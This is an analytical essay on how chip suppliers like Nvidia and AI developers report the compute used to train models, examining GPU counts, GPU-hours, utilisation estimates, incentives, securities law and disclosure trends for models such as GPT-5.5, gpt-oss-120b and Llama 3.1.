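Brockman's "first" also seems to conflict with an earlier Nvidia post about GPT-5.5, a previous OpenAI model. Nvidia wrote that the two companies had jointly brought into service the first GB200 NVL72 cluster with 100,000 GPUs, that the cluster had "completed multiple large-scale training runs", and that GPT-5.5 was "the product of that infrastructure running at full strength". Most readers would conclude that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 on 100,000 GPUs. If they are right, Brockman's later claim is true only because of the words "more than".

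More likely, Nvidia was describing the size of a cluster and Brockman the size of a training run. OpenAI may have divided the cluster among several jobs. Even if it gave one job the whole cluster, it may have kept some GPUs as spares, as Reflection did. At Reflection's ratio, about 89,000 GPUs in a 100,000-GPU cluster would be training the model. Both companies could then be correct, but a database entry of "100,000 GPUs" for GPT-5.5's training run would be wrong.

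### GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2

The main difference between OpenAI's and Nvidia's accounts of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, is that Nvidia's includes the word "entirely". OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), published on 5 February, that the model was "co-designed for, trained with, and served on NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 systems". The next day, Nvidia updated a blog post to say that the model was "trained and served entirely on GB200 NVL72".

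OpenAI did not write "entirely", and its wording would still be accurate if some of the training had taken place on other machines. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI told Nvidia privately that there were no other machines or a writer at Nvidia wanted a stronger sentence.

OpenAI may also have made GPT-5.3-Codex by further training a model it already had, as developers often do. It described GPT-5.3-Codex as combining the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning of GPT-5.2, but did not say in the announcement whether it had pretrained a new model. If GPT-5.3-Codex started from GPT-5.2, much of the computation behind it would have happened earlier, on GPT-5.2's hardware, which by Nvidia's own account included the older Hopper generation. "Entirely" could then be true only of the new training.

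Neither company gave a number of GPUs or hours, so this would have little effect on a compute estimate. It does matter for anyone who uses such statements to decide which chips a developer needed.

*As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA* (Eassa, December 2025) originally reported that OpenAI had trained and deployed GPT-5.2 on Nvidia infrastructure, "including NVIDIA Hopper and GB200 NVL72 systems". In February, Nvidia rewrote the opening to add GPT-5.3-Codex but left most of the rest alone. The later version still describes a December model announcement by the video company Runway as "last week". Nvidia invites readers at the end of the post to check back for more OpenAI models, so anyone who quotes the page should record the date they read it.

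In a statement about GPT-5.2 that Wccftech quoted, OpenAI wrote that Microsoft's Azure data centres and Nvidia GPUs, "including H100, H200, and GB200-NVL72", underpin its "at-scale training infrastructure". This describes the machines OpenAI uses for training in general, whereas Eassa's similar sentence is about the machines used to train one model. He may have had separate information about GPT-5.2, but he could equally have applied a general description of OpenAI's machines to that model.

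Eassa also put training and deployment together. His sentence would be accurate if OpenAI had trained GPT-5.2 on Hopper and served it on GB200, done the reverse, or used both for each purpose. A GPU in a GB200 rack has about two and a half times the peak 16-bit throughput of an H100, so a reader who knew the exact number of GPU-hours but not the mix of chips could still misestimate the training compute by that factor.

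Microsoft is much less prominent in Nvidia's account than in OpenAI's. OpenAI credited its "long-standing partners NVIDIA and Microsoft." Eassa credited only Nvidia when he described how OpenAI trained the model, and Microsoft's Azure appears near the end in a list of clouds that offer Blackwell chips.

### gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI and Nvidia come closest to agreement on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI wrote in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the training run took 2.1 million H100-hours, and that the smaller model needed "almost 10x fewer". Nvidia gave figures of "over 2.1 million hours" on H100s for the larger model and "about 10x less" for the smaller on its technical blog.

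Nvidia also published a newsroom post for the release. It mentioned that OpenAI had trained the models on H100s but left out the hours, so a reader who saw only that post could not have used the formula. Nvidia devoted far more of the post to how fast its newer Blackwell chips could run the models.

Since the figure is in GPU-hours, the main unknown left is utilisation. (A cluster of 100,000 GPUs gets through 2.1 million GPU-hours in 21 hours.) With the H100's 16-bit peak and 30% utilisation, the calculation is:

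2.1 million × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.30 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At 50% utilisation, the answer is 3.7 × 10²⁴. The gap is a factor of 1.7, compared with 16 in the Astra example.

The architecture formula suggests that even this range may be too high. According to Nvidia, gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. To use 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, OpenAI would have had to train it on about 73 trillion tokens, and 3.7 × 10²⁴ would take about 122 trillion. Reflection used 23.8 trillion for Beam, a model with more than four times as many active parameters. OpenAI may have used that much text, but low utilisation seems a simpler explanation. At Beam's 14% utilisation, the total falls to about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the implied token count to 34 trillion. Allowing for attention would lower the token count further.

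The two companies agree on the GPU-hours, but a careful reader's estimate of the training compute still spans almost a factor of four, which is a narrow range for this subject.

The small differences in wording are probably accidental. OpenAI's "2.1 million" is rounded, so the true number could be anywhere between 2.05 and 2.15 million. Nvidia's "over 2.1 million" is a narrower claim, which it could justify only if OpenAI had given it a more precise figure. It is more likely that a writer added "over" out of habit. The possible error is about 2%, which is much smaller than the uncertainty about utilisation.

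A more important difference is the context. In the model card, OpenAI's figure comes right after a passage on filtering the pretraining data, which suggests that the hours cover pretraining and perhaps nothing else. On Nvidia's blog, the figure follows a description of the finished models, so readers would reasonably assume that it covers all of the training, including reinforcement learning.

### How the accounts differ

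The same few differences turn up in model after model, but they have very different effects on an estimate.

Mistakes about units are the largest and often the easiest to catch. For Astra, confusing racks with GPUs leads to a cluster that could not exist. Confusing modules with GPUs is more dangerous because it only doubles the answer, which still looks plausible.

The stage of training is harder to recover once a summary omits it. Clark said "pretraining", Axios wrote "training run", and Huang wrote "trained on". Each version is a fair summary of the one before, but a reader of the last can't tell whether reinforcement learning is included. With Beam, including it or not changed the GPU count by about 70%. Nvidia can be precise about stages when it suits the company. In the same post as its claim about GPT-5.3-Codex, Nvidia wrote that Runway had developed its Gen-4.5 model entirely on Nvidia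 GPUs "across initial research and development, pre-training, post-training and inference", though it gave no quantity for any of them.

Rounding has done little harm so far. Huang's "~100K+" oddly combines "about" and "more than", but OpenAI's "more than 100,000" is hardly more exact. Some of the press dropped the qualifier and reported a minimum as a total, which matters only if the true count is well above 100,000.

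Nvidia's silence about rival hardware poses the same problem as its claims of exclusivity, because most readers rule out other machines even when Nvidia doesn't write "entirely". According to 卜's Chinese summary of Brockman's interview, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*, OpenAI is developing an alternative, its own chip called Jalapeño, while keeping its close partnership with Nvidia. There is no evidence that OpenAI used Jalapeño to train Astra, but if it had, readers shouldn't expect Nvidia's chief executive to mention it in a congratulatory post.

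Supplier statements can err in either direction. Confusing units, or confusing a cluster with a training run, usually makes the estimate too high, while leaving out a competitor's chips makes it too low. Readers therefore can't correct for a supplier's enthusiasm by subtracting a fixed percentage.

### Why a repeated number is not a second source

ChatSlide's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived With GPT-6 Astra* (2026) repeated Clark's statement about 100,000 GPUs from Wikipedia and added that it matches Huang's figure "almost exactly", implying that each figure supports the other. OpenAI had given its figure to reporters three days before Huang posted, so he or his staff could have taken the number from OpenAI. In that case, the two figures would match even if the number was wrong.

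Suppose a reader is 80% confident in OpenAI's count, and an independent inspector then checks the machines. The inspector would agree with OpenAI 90% of the time if the count were right and 10% of the time if it were wrong. If the inspector agrees, the reader's confidence should rise to 97%. Agreement from someone who merely copied OpenAI's number should leave the reader at 80%, because that person would agree whether or not the count was right.

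Nvidia knows roughly how many chips it has shipped for OpenAI's use, so Huang might hesitate to repeat an impossible number. He would be much less likely to object to one that was 20% too high, particularly because Nvidia is also an investor in OpenAI. If he would repeat a correct count 90% of the time and a wrong one 70% of the time, a reader who was 80% confident in the count should become about 84% confident after seeing him repeat it. These percentages are made up, but it is hard to find reasonable values that would make Huang's post strong evidence for the count.

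Axios and 第一财经 both reported what OpenAI had told journalists, and Brockman speaks for the same company, so all three count as one source of evidence about the machines. The press reports are still good evidence that OpenAI made the claim, and they help with details such as Clark's reference to pretraining.

The one new detail in Huang's post was the type of GPU, which, as Soha noted, OpenAI had not named. This detail was useful because the chip type sets the peak FLOP/s in the formula, though most of the coverage was about the 100,000 figure. A chip maker knows first-hand which products it has delivered, and Cheddar had already reported that the racks at Abilene held GB200 chips.

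The earlier post about GPT-5.5 is also better evidence than Huang's that OpenAI had access to a cluster of this size. Nvidia wrote it before the Astra briefing, so it can't have copied the figure from there, and its own staff had helped bring the cluster into service. But Nvidia did not name the site, and OpenAI may have used a different cluster for Astra.

Nvidia almost certainly copied its GPU-hours figure for gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI. Both companies gave the same two digits, and a chip maker can't normally observe a customer's GPU-hours. Nvidia was unusually open about this in a note on its updated blog post, crediting the new material to "the latest model information from OpenAI".

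## Why suppliers and developers publicise or play down training scale

Huang's post about GPT-6 Astra was weak evidence for OpenAI's GPU count partly because Nvidia had reasons to repeat a flattering number whether or not it was right. Economists have modelled how much a listener can learn from a speaker with such incentives. Their models are a useful starting point, although several of the assumptions fail for training compute.

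### How much cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that takes the speaker little effort to make and carries no penalty if it is wrong. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a speaker who knows a number and a listener who must act on what the speaker says. They showed that the speaker will in effect reveal only which of several ranges the number lies in. The more the speaker's and listener's interests differ, the fewer ranges there can be.

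Suppose a developer used between 0 and 200,000 GPUs, with every number equally likely, and its supplier knows the true number. A listener wants to guess the number correctly, but the supplier wants the guess to be 20,000 too high. If the listener believed exact numbers, a supplier whose customer had used 100,000 GPUs would say 120,000. The listener would learn to subtract 20,000, the supplier would start adding 40,000, and before long the listener could learn nothing from exact numbers.

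The supplier can credibly make two vaguer claims, "fewer than 60,000" and "more than 60,000". A listener guesses the middle of the range, which is 30,000 for the first claim and 130,000 for the second. If the true number is exactly 60,000, the supplier would like the listener to guess 80,000, which is equally far from both guesses. The supplier prefers the first claim if the true number is below 60,000 and the second if it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

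In this example, the dividing line is 100,000 minus twice the amount by which the supplier wants to exaggerate. If the supplier wants the guess to be 50,000 too high, the line falls to zero and no claim is worth believing. If it wants the guess to be only 10,000 too high, its claims can credibly distinguish three ranges. The upper range is wider than the lower one, so a supplier that wants to exaggerate can be more precise about small numbers than about large ones.

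According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on cheap talk, a speaker can reveal everything to a listener who wants the same thing, but the listener learns nothing if their interests are directly opposed. A supplier's interests partly match its audience's. A company choosing chips wants to know whether they work in large clusters, and a supplier whose chips do work wants the company to know it.

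Phrases such as "thousands of GPUs" and "more than 100,000" resemble the model's ranges. They are weak evidence for the model, though, because a customer's wish for secrecy or a publicist's lack of interest would produce the same phrases.

The model also assumes that the listener knows the speaker's bias and corrects for it, but the journalists who turned Huang's 100,000 GPUs into 100,000 racks inflated his figure instead. It assumes that the speaker knows the truth, which a chip maker often doesn't, and that lying carries no penalty, which is only partly right. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places lying without penalty at one end of a continuum and, at the other, speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied a speaker with two channels, only one of which carries a penalty for misreporting.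 This is closer to the position of a supplier that publishes both social media posts and audited accounts.

### When silence is bad news

Working separately in 1981, Grossman and Milgrom each concluded that if a speaker can prove a claim, listeners should treat silence as bad news.

For example, there might be five developers that used 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and investors who prefer more. If no developer discloses its figure, investors assume that each used the average, 3, so the developer that used 5 proves its figure. The average of the other four is now 2.5, so the developers that used 4 and 3 also gain by proving theirs. The average of the last two is 1.5, so the developer that used 2 does the same, and the only one still silent must have used 1.

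Real developers don't behave like this. Very few of the open-model releases that Islam and Zaman checked met their standard for disclosing compute, whereas the theory predicts that nearly all would. At least three of its assumptions fail:

- A developer can't easily prove its training compute to outsiders, who can't inspect the machines.
- Disclosure has a price, because rivals read it too.
- Listeners don't agree on which direction is good. An investor may be impressed by a large figure that worries a regulator.

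Suppliers also have innocent reasons to say nothing, since they may not know the figure or may have promised the customer not to reveal it. OpenAI's silence about the length of Astra's training run is therefore poor evidence that the run was short.

### What a supplier gains

A famous model gives its chip supplier a reference sale, meaning one the supplier can cite to other buyers. The Next Web applied the term to Astra's training run and noted that Nvidia had not yet booked revenue from the 400,000 further GPUs Huang mentioned. The title of TechSpot's article, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, also links his AGI claim to chip sales.

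A sale is better publicity for a chip supplier when the customer could have bought from someone else. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips and has ordered Google's TPUs, so Nvidia had good reason to announce in November 2025 that Anthropic would run on its hardware "for the first time", as Nvidia put it in that quarter's results. Amazon has the same reason to publicise how many Trainium chips Claude runs on.

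Training scale also supports a supplier's forecasts of demand. In August, Nvidia (2026) quoted Huang as saying that "compute is revenue", meaning that developers earn more when they have more chips. Customers who believe this have a reason to order chips when a rival trains on 100,000 GPUs.

Nvidia has made large spending commitments that depend on continued demand for its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reported that its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months. Nvidia's latest quarterly gross margin implies that it spends about $29 billion a quarter making what it sells, so the commitments would cover more than three years at the present rate. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of them, but it would still be in trouble if customers decided they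 had enough chips. Data centres bring in about 93% of its sales, so no other part of its business is large enough to absorb the loss.

Nvidia's share price depends on the same expectations, and the company pays its staff partly in shares. These incentives don't show that any particular GPU count is false, because a supplier has the same motive to talk about its sales whether they are excellent or poor.

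### Nvidia's stakes in its customers

Nvidia has invested directly in several of the developers it makes statements about. It put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026, according to The Next Web. It also announced an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic in November 2025, and listed that investment among its achievements in its February 2026 results.

The current value of Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic is hard to find. Investors often look at Nvidia's 13F, a quarterly list of American-listed shares that large investment holders must file, but TechSpot pointed out that the form omits private companies such as these two. It now includes Nvidia's $10 billion investment in xAI, made in January 2026, because SpaceX absorbed xAI the next month and later listed its shares.

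Nvidia's accounts showed holdings of $109.7 billion on 25 October 2026, with $44.2 billion in listed shares and $65.5 billion in private companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). If Nvidia still valued its OpenAI stake at the $30 billion it paid, that stake would be nearly half of the private total. UA.News' *Value of Nvidia’s stakes in private companies rises to $65.5 billion* also lists Reflection and Crusoe among the private companies. Nvidia therefore owns or has owned stakes in most of the American developers whose models and clusters have been discussed so far.

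These totals are easy to misread. The Next Web wrote in September that Nvidia held $99 billion in shares of its own customers, but that figure matches the total of all shares and private holdings in Nvidia's July accounts. About $25 billion of it was probably Intel stock, in which Nvidia had invested $5 billion, as TechSpot reported. Intel is a partner that will design processors for Nvidia, and is hardly a customer in the sense that OpenAI is.

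Nvidia spent $58 billion on shares in other companies in the first nine months of its fiscal year, up from $5 billion in the same period a year earlier. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, quotes an analyst's warning that Nvidia is now "double exposed". If the AI boom slows, Nvidia could lose both sales and the value of its investments.

The investments give a supplier a second way to profit from good publicity about a customer. When a private company sells new shares at a higher price, Nvidia revalues the shares it already holds and records the increase as income. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported $7.5 billion of such gains on private companies and $23.7 billion on all its shareholdings. The larger figure was about 17% of its pre-tax profit. An announcement that helps a developer sell shares at a higher price can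 therefore increase Nvidia's profit before the developer buys another chip. Nobody has shown that a GPU count had this effect, and investors in OpenAI presumably consider many other things. But Nvidia's endorsement does influence investors. The venture capitalist Umesh Padval said in Infobae's *Nvidia casi triplicó desde enero el valor de sus inversiones en empresas* (2026) that everyone felt safe when Nvidia was a shareholder.

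Nvidia has also guaranteed some of its customers' debts. In August 2026, it agreed to cover up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a site in Ohio if OpenAI defaults. In return, the site will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. The guarantees end early if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating, so Nvidia benefits when lenders think well of OpenAI. The first guarantee takes effect only when the first building is ready, in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, and Nvidia had paid nothing on any of its guarantees by November, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026).

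Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) noted that critics call a supplier's investments in its customers circular, because a customer can spend the money on the supplier's chips. This makes the customer's order weaker evidence of demand, as Broadcom's backstop did for Anthropic's order. The hardware count can still be accurate, since the chips are real and can train a model.

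### Why developers talk, and why they stop

Developers have their own reasons to publicise scale. A company that wants to raise billions for chips needs to show that it can use them, and a first run on more than 100,000 GPUs is a good demonstration. Publicity can also help with recruitment, because researchers want to work where they will have plenty of hardware. A developer that says nothing while a competitor announces a giant cluster may seem to have fallen behind.

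Developers also have reasons to play down the figure or withhold it. The strongest is probably secrecy. A rival that knows a model's training compute and its number of active parameters can use the architecture formula to get the number of training tokens, by dividing the compute by six times the parameter count. A GPU count alone reveals much less, so a developer can disclose it to look large without helping competitors much. This may be why OpenAI's executives gave journalists the count but withheld the other inputs to the formulas.

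Regulation also encourages developers to play down training scale. Where a law imposes duties above a set number of FLOP, a developer near that threshold has a reason to count only the final run or to leave out reinforcement learning. A developer far above the threshold has less to gain from this, since nobody would believe that Astra's run fell below 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers may also play down scale because of cost. Investors who admire a big training run may be less pleased by how much it cost, and a developer looks more impressive if it matches a rival's model with a tenth of the chips.

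A developer can satisfy some of these audiences by using different measures. It can report its number of GPUs when it wants to look big, and GPU-hours or the cost of the final training run when it wants to look efficient. Each figure may be correct, but comparing one developer's cluster with another's final run is meaningless.

A developer that publicly tells investors it used 10²⁷ FLOP can't comfortably tell a regulator that it used 10²⁵, because the regulator can read the same statement. This should make explicit FLOP figures more trustworthy than GPU counts, but it also gives the developer a reason not to publish one.

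The developer's preferences also shape what its supplier publishes. A supplier that embarrasses a large customer risks losing orders, so it will usually ask the customer before publishing a figure. Outsiders therefore see mostly the figures that suited both companies. A supplier would probably never publish a chip count that made its customer look wasteful, even if the count made the supplier look good.

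### Posts, keynotes and filings

American securities law makes errors in some statements riskier than errors in others. A listed company's most formal statements are in its reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. The SEC's rules specify what a quarterly report must contain, the chief executive and finance chief must certify it, and the company must have procedures for collecting the information. These requirements don't apply to a post on X or a keynote speech.

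Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud, covers false statements in any medium, including informal ones, if they are important to investors and the speaker made them knowingly or recklessly. In its August report, Nvidia lists Huang's X account among the channels it uses to inform investors and warns that posts there "may be deemed material", but says they are not part of the report. A deliberately false GPU count posted there could in principle lead to a lawsuit, but it would not have gone through the checks that apply to Nvidia's financial accounts.

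Those checks do little to help readers interested in training compute, because the formal reports contain almost nothing about it and the figures that journalists quote about training runs come from the channels with the fewest checks. In August, Nvidia disclosed that one direct customer had provided 16% of the quarter's revenue, but did not name it. The name might not have revealed who was using the chips, since direct customers include server makers and distributors as well as cloud companies and developers.

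### The cryptocurrency-mining case

The closest precedent for a supplier misdescribing what its customers did with its chips involves cryptocurrency. In 2017, many people bought Nvidia's gaming GPUs for mining, which means verifying cryptocurrency transactions in exchange for new coins. Investors cared because gamers are steadier customers than miners, who stop buying when coin prices fall.

Nvidia reported strong growth in its gaming business in two consecutive quarterly reports without disclosing that cryptocurrency mining was a significant cause, although the SEC (2022) found that it had information showing this. The SEC also found the omission misleading because Nvidia had mentioned cryptocurrency demand in other parts of its business, which gave the impression that gaming was largely unaffected. According to ZDNet's *SEC issues Nvidia $5.5m fine over inadequate cryptomining disclosures*,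 the SEC found that senior managers had privately wanted to capture miners' demand while protecting the gaming business.

On 6 May 2022, Nvidia agreed to pay a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. It now takes in that much revenue about every six minutes. The SEC had charged it with inadequate disclosure procedures and with violating provisions that don't require proof of intent. Nvidia had not mined cryptocurrency itself, but the law firm Goodwin concluded in *SEC Enforcement Broadens Its Crypto Focus* (2022) that a company's ties to cryptocurrency can affect what it must disclose even if those ties are indirect or unintended.

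Nvidia's August report describes a lawsuit that shareholders had filed in December 2018. They accuse the company and some of its executives of making false or misleading statements about how mining affected demand for GPUs. A district court dismissed the case in March 2021, and an appeals court revived part of it in August 2023. Nvidia appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard arguments but dismissed the appeal on 11 December 2024 as "improvidently granted", meaning that the justices decided they should not have taken the case. The dismissal left the appeals court's judgment in place without endorsing it.

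The suit went back to the district court in February 2025. On 25 March 2026, that court allowed it to proceed as a class action for people who bought Nvidia shares between 10 August 2017 and 15 November 2018. As of August 2026, Nvidia had set aside no money for it and considered a loss reasonably possible but not probable. Nearly eight years after the investors sued, no court has decided whether the statements were false.

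The investors who sued Nvidia relied partly on an outside consultancy's estimate of how much the company had earned from cryptocurrency miners. Nvidia argued before the Supreme Court that such an estimate could not replace specific facts about what the company knew, but the court dismissed the appeal without settling the question. An investor who sued over a false claim about training compute would probably have to rely on outside estimates too.

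The case is a worrying precedent because it suggests that a supplier can know more about its customers' use of chips than it publishes, at least in aggregate. But unlike a GPU count in an announcement, Nvidia's omission was in a formal report and concerned the source of its own revenue. Nvidia also played down what its customers were doing, whereas it has more reason to play up their AI training.

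### What the law leaves out

A misstatement matters legally only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. An error that would ruin a compute estimate could easily be immaterial to a shareholder. Suppose Huang had overstated OpenAI's count by 20,000 GPUs. At an assumed $40,000 each, those GPUs would be worth $0.8 billion, or 0.7% of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter. The actual effect would be even smaller, because Nvidia's revenue depends on how many chips it sold, not on how many OpenAI used in one run.

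The law protects opinions more than statements of fact. Huang's view that artificial general intelligence has arrived would be very hard to challenge in court because people don't agree on what the term means, but somebody could check the number of GPUs stated in the same post.

Investors generally can't win a suit over a listed company's forward-looking statement, such as a forecast, if it came with adequate warnings or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. This is why earnings calls open with a legal notice. Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) began with a warning that results might differ materially and that the company had no general obligation to update what it said. This protection can apply to a claim that GPUs are "coming online next", but not to a claim that OpenAI has already trained a model on them.

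Saying nothing is even safer for a supplier. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that private investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission, although they can if the omission makes another statement misleading. A supplier that withholds duration and utilisation figures to protect its customer's confidentiality therefore faces little legal risk.

The law also protects only some of the people who rely on these figures. Nvidia's shareholders can sue if a false statement cost them money, but a journalist, regulator or research institute that put the same number into a database cannot.

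### Whether customers and reputation keep suppliers honest

Suppliers arguably don't need much legal pressure to be truthful. Their customers know the real figures and can contradict them, and a company that speaks to investors every quarter has good reason to avoid a reputation for inventing numbers.

Customers have helped to correct the record. Broadcom's Charlie Kawwas denied that OpenAI was the mystery buyer while OpenAI's president sat beside him. But analysts had made the mistaken identification, and neither company had an interest in preserving it. A developer has less reason to correct a supplier that overstates the developer's hardware, especially if the supplier is also its shareholder and guarantor. The developer would be more likely to object to a figure that was too low, revealed a secret or caused trouble with a regulator.

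Concern for reputation does most to keep suppliers honest when outsiders can check their claims. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in late 2025 that the company had "visibility" to $500 billion of revenue from its Blackwell and Rubin chips by the end of 2026. Nvidia's data-centre sales from late January 2025 to late October 2026 were roughly $460 billion, and the company expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter. Some of those sales were of older chips, but the forecast still looks more cautious than boastful. Kress had good reason to be careful because anyone could compare her figure with the accounts a year later.

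A supplier has reason not to exaggerate the scale of a customer's training run if the gain would be smaller than the chance of discovery multiplied by the damage discovery would do. If the damage would be 100 times the gain, exaggerating is not worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds 1%. That chance is close to 100% for a false claim of a 7.2-million-GPU cluster, but it may well be below 1% for a GPU count that is 20% too high, unless the developer publishes its own figure or a former employee reveals the real one.

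Reputation also restrains people less once they leave a company. Huang made many of Nvidia's best-known statements about customers' hardware, and CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns, board of directors announce* (2026) reported that he resigned in November 2026. If one of his figures turns out to be wrong, his successors will have to explain it.

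## Developers' own reports, voluntary and required by law

Readers would have little need for a supplier's GPU count if developers published their own training compute. Meta did so in July 2024 for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of three models it released for anyone to download. Its figures are unusually complete for a model of that size, and they show how much an outsider can check when a developer is open.

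### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama team, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reported that the model has 405 billion parameters and that pretraining used 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It isn't a mixture-of-experts model, so every parameter counts in the architecture formula:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta presumably used the same rule, so the match proves little. The number of GPU-hours is a better test because it comes from a record of the machines. Meta's model card gives 30.84 million hours on H100s. (Nvidia reproduces the card in its software catalogue with a note that the model is not its own, which is a good way for a supplier to repeat a customer's figure.) If the GPUs had run at their 16-bit peak the whole time, they would have performed:

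30.84 million × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Dividing 3.8 × 10²⁵ by this gives a utilisation of about 35%. Meta reported 43% with 8,192 GPUs, 41% with 16,384, and 38% when it trained on very long texts. If 41% is typical of the run, the 35% calculated from the hours is about a sixth lower than Meta's figure.

Lost time explains part of the gap. Meta's 41% utilisation figure covers the time when training was running, and more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. If the share was exactly 90%, utilisation over the full elapsed time was about 37%. The job stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, and 419 of those stops were unplanned.

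Most of the rest is probably attention, which the formula partly leaves out. With Llama's 126 layers and internal width of 16,384, attention adds about 4% to the computation for texts of 8,192 tokens and about 67% for texts of 131,072 tokens. Meta trained on longer texts for only about 800 billion tokens, so attention adds at most about 7% to the whole run. It isn't clear whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include those 800 billion, and if they don't, the total rises by another 5%. With these corrections, the GPU-hours imply a utilisation of roughly 37% to 39%, which matches 41% utilisation with 90% to 95% of the time useful.

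The figures therefore fit together well, although all of them come from Meta. Outsiders can download the model and check its parameter count, but they can't check the number of tokens or hours. An honest mistake would probably have made the figures inconsistent. For example, if Meta had mistyped 15.6 trillion tokens as 25.6 trillion, the hours would imply a utilisation of 57%, far above anything it reported. A dishonest developer could, however, choose false numbers that agree with each other.

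Meta also said that its cluster had 24,000 GPUs and that training Llama used at most about 16,000 of them. A supplier that accurately described the cluster could have led readers to overestimate the number of GPUs used by about 50%.

Even though Meta disclosed this much, Notebookcheck misreported some of it. The site gave 39.3 million GPU-hours for the 405B model, which is the total for all three Llama 3.1 models. It also gave 16.55 trillion training tokens, a number that Meta's researchers had predicted would be ideal for a slightly smaller model. Its figure of "over 54 days" for pretraining apparently came from the period in which Meta counted interruptions to training. A reader could have caught the first error, because 16,384 GPUs can run for only 21 million GPU-hours in 54 days. The 30.84 million GPU-hours that Meta reported would have taken at least 78 days.

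### Who still publishes compute

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, including nine about compute. It assessed each company's flagship model as of May 2025 and found that only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run.

| Company | Compute questions satisfied, out of 9 |
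|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 4 |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 2 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 1 |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0 |

DeepSeek earned its four points for disclosing its training time, hardware, compute provider, and how it divides compute among its teams. The four companies with one point got it for naming their compute provider, which reveals little in the case of Amazon and Google because they provide their own compute.

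Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models that, on Epoch AI's estimates, had used the most compute. People ask less often about the companies that disclose most, such as IBM, which put the cost of its final pretraining run at about $2 million.

The index measures whether a company has published something, and nobody checked IBM's or Writer's numbers against their machines. A company can earn a point without giving a number if it explains that it lacks the information and names the company that has it. This rule is sensible because a developer that rents its machines may need its cloud company to tell it how much energy a run used. Some developers therefore depend on their suppliers for parts of their own disclosures.

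Disclosure seems to be getting worse. The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though the two scores are only roughly comparable because 55 of the questions were new and the list of companies had changed. AI21 Labs is a clearer example, because it reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its model in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. Seven companies agreed to submit their own reports in 2025, down from 14 in 2024. Nvidia, which develops models as well as selling chips, was among those that declined.

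Meta has become less open too. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Meta did publish an emissions figure, from which outsiders can roughly estimate GPU-hours. It had estimated 8,930 tons of carbon dioxide for the 30.84 million GPU-hours of Llama 3.1 405B. At the same rate, which assumes equally carbon-intensive electricity, the 1,999 tons it gave for Llama 4 would be about 6.9 million H100-hours.

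The newer disclosures vary widely in detail. Reflection's 2026 report on Beam is fuller than Meta's on Llama, while OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave no hardware figures. Some developers publish GPU-hours instead of FLOP, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss and DeepSeek for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's figures later became part of an argument over export controls.

### Grok's multiples

xAI has often described its training compute as a multiple of something else. When it released Grok 3 in February 2025, it claimed to have used ten times the compute of previous state-of-the-art models. At the launch of Grok 4 that July, it claimed 100 times as much training as for Grok 2.

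These claims are less precise than they sound because their baselines are unclear. For Grok 3, the "previous" models could include GPT-4, at Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵. People also use "ten times" loosely. If the true multiple was anywhere from 7 to 14, Grok 3's training compute could be between 1.5 × 10²⁶ and 5.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, the 100,000 GPUs that Nvidia announced for Colossus would need between 50 and about 180 days to do that much work. The claim is consistent with Nvidia's count, but a range this wide would also be consistent with many other counts.

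The Grok 4 claim is even weaker. If the multiple of 100 is the product of two steps of "about ten", and each step could be from 7 to 14, the true multiple could be anywhere from 49 to 196. xAI also appears never to have published a FLOP figure for Grok 2, the baseline for that multiple.

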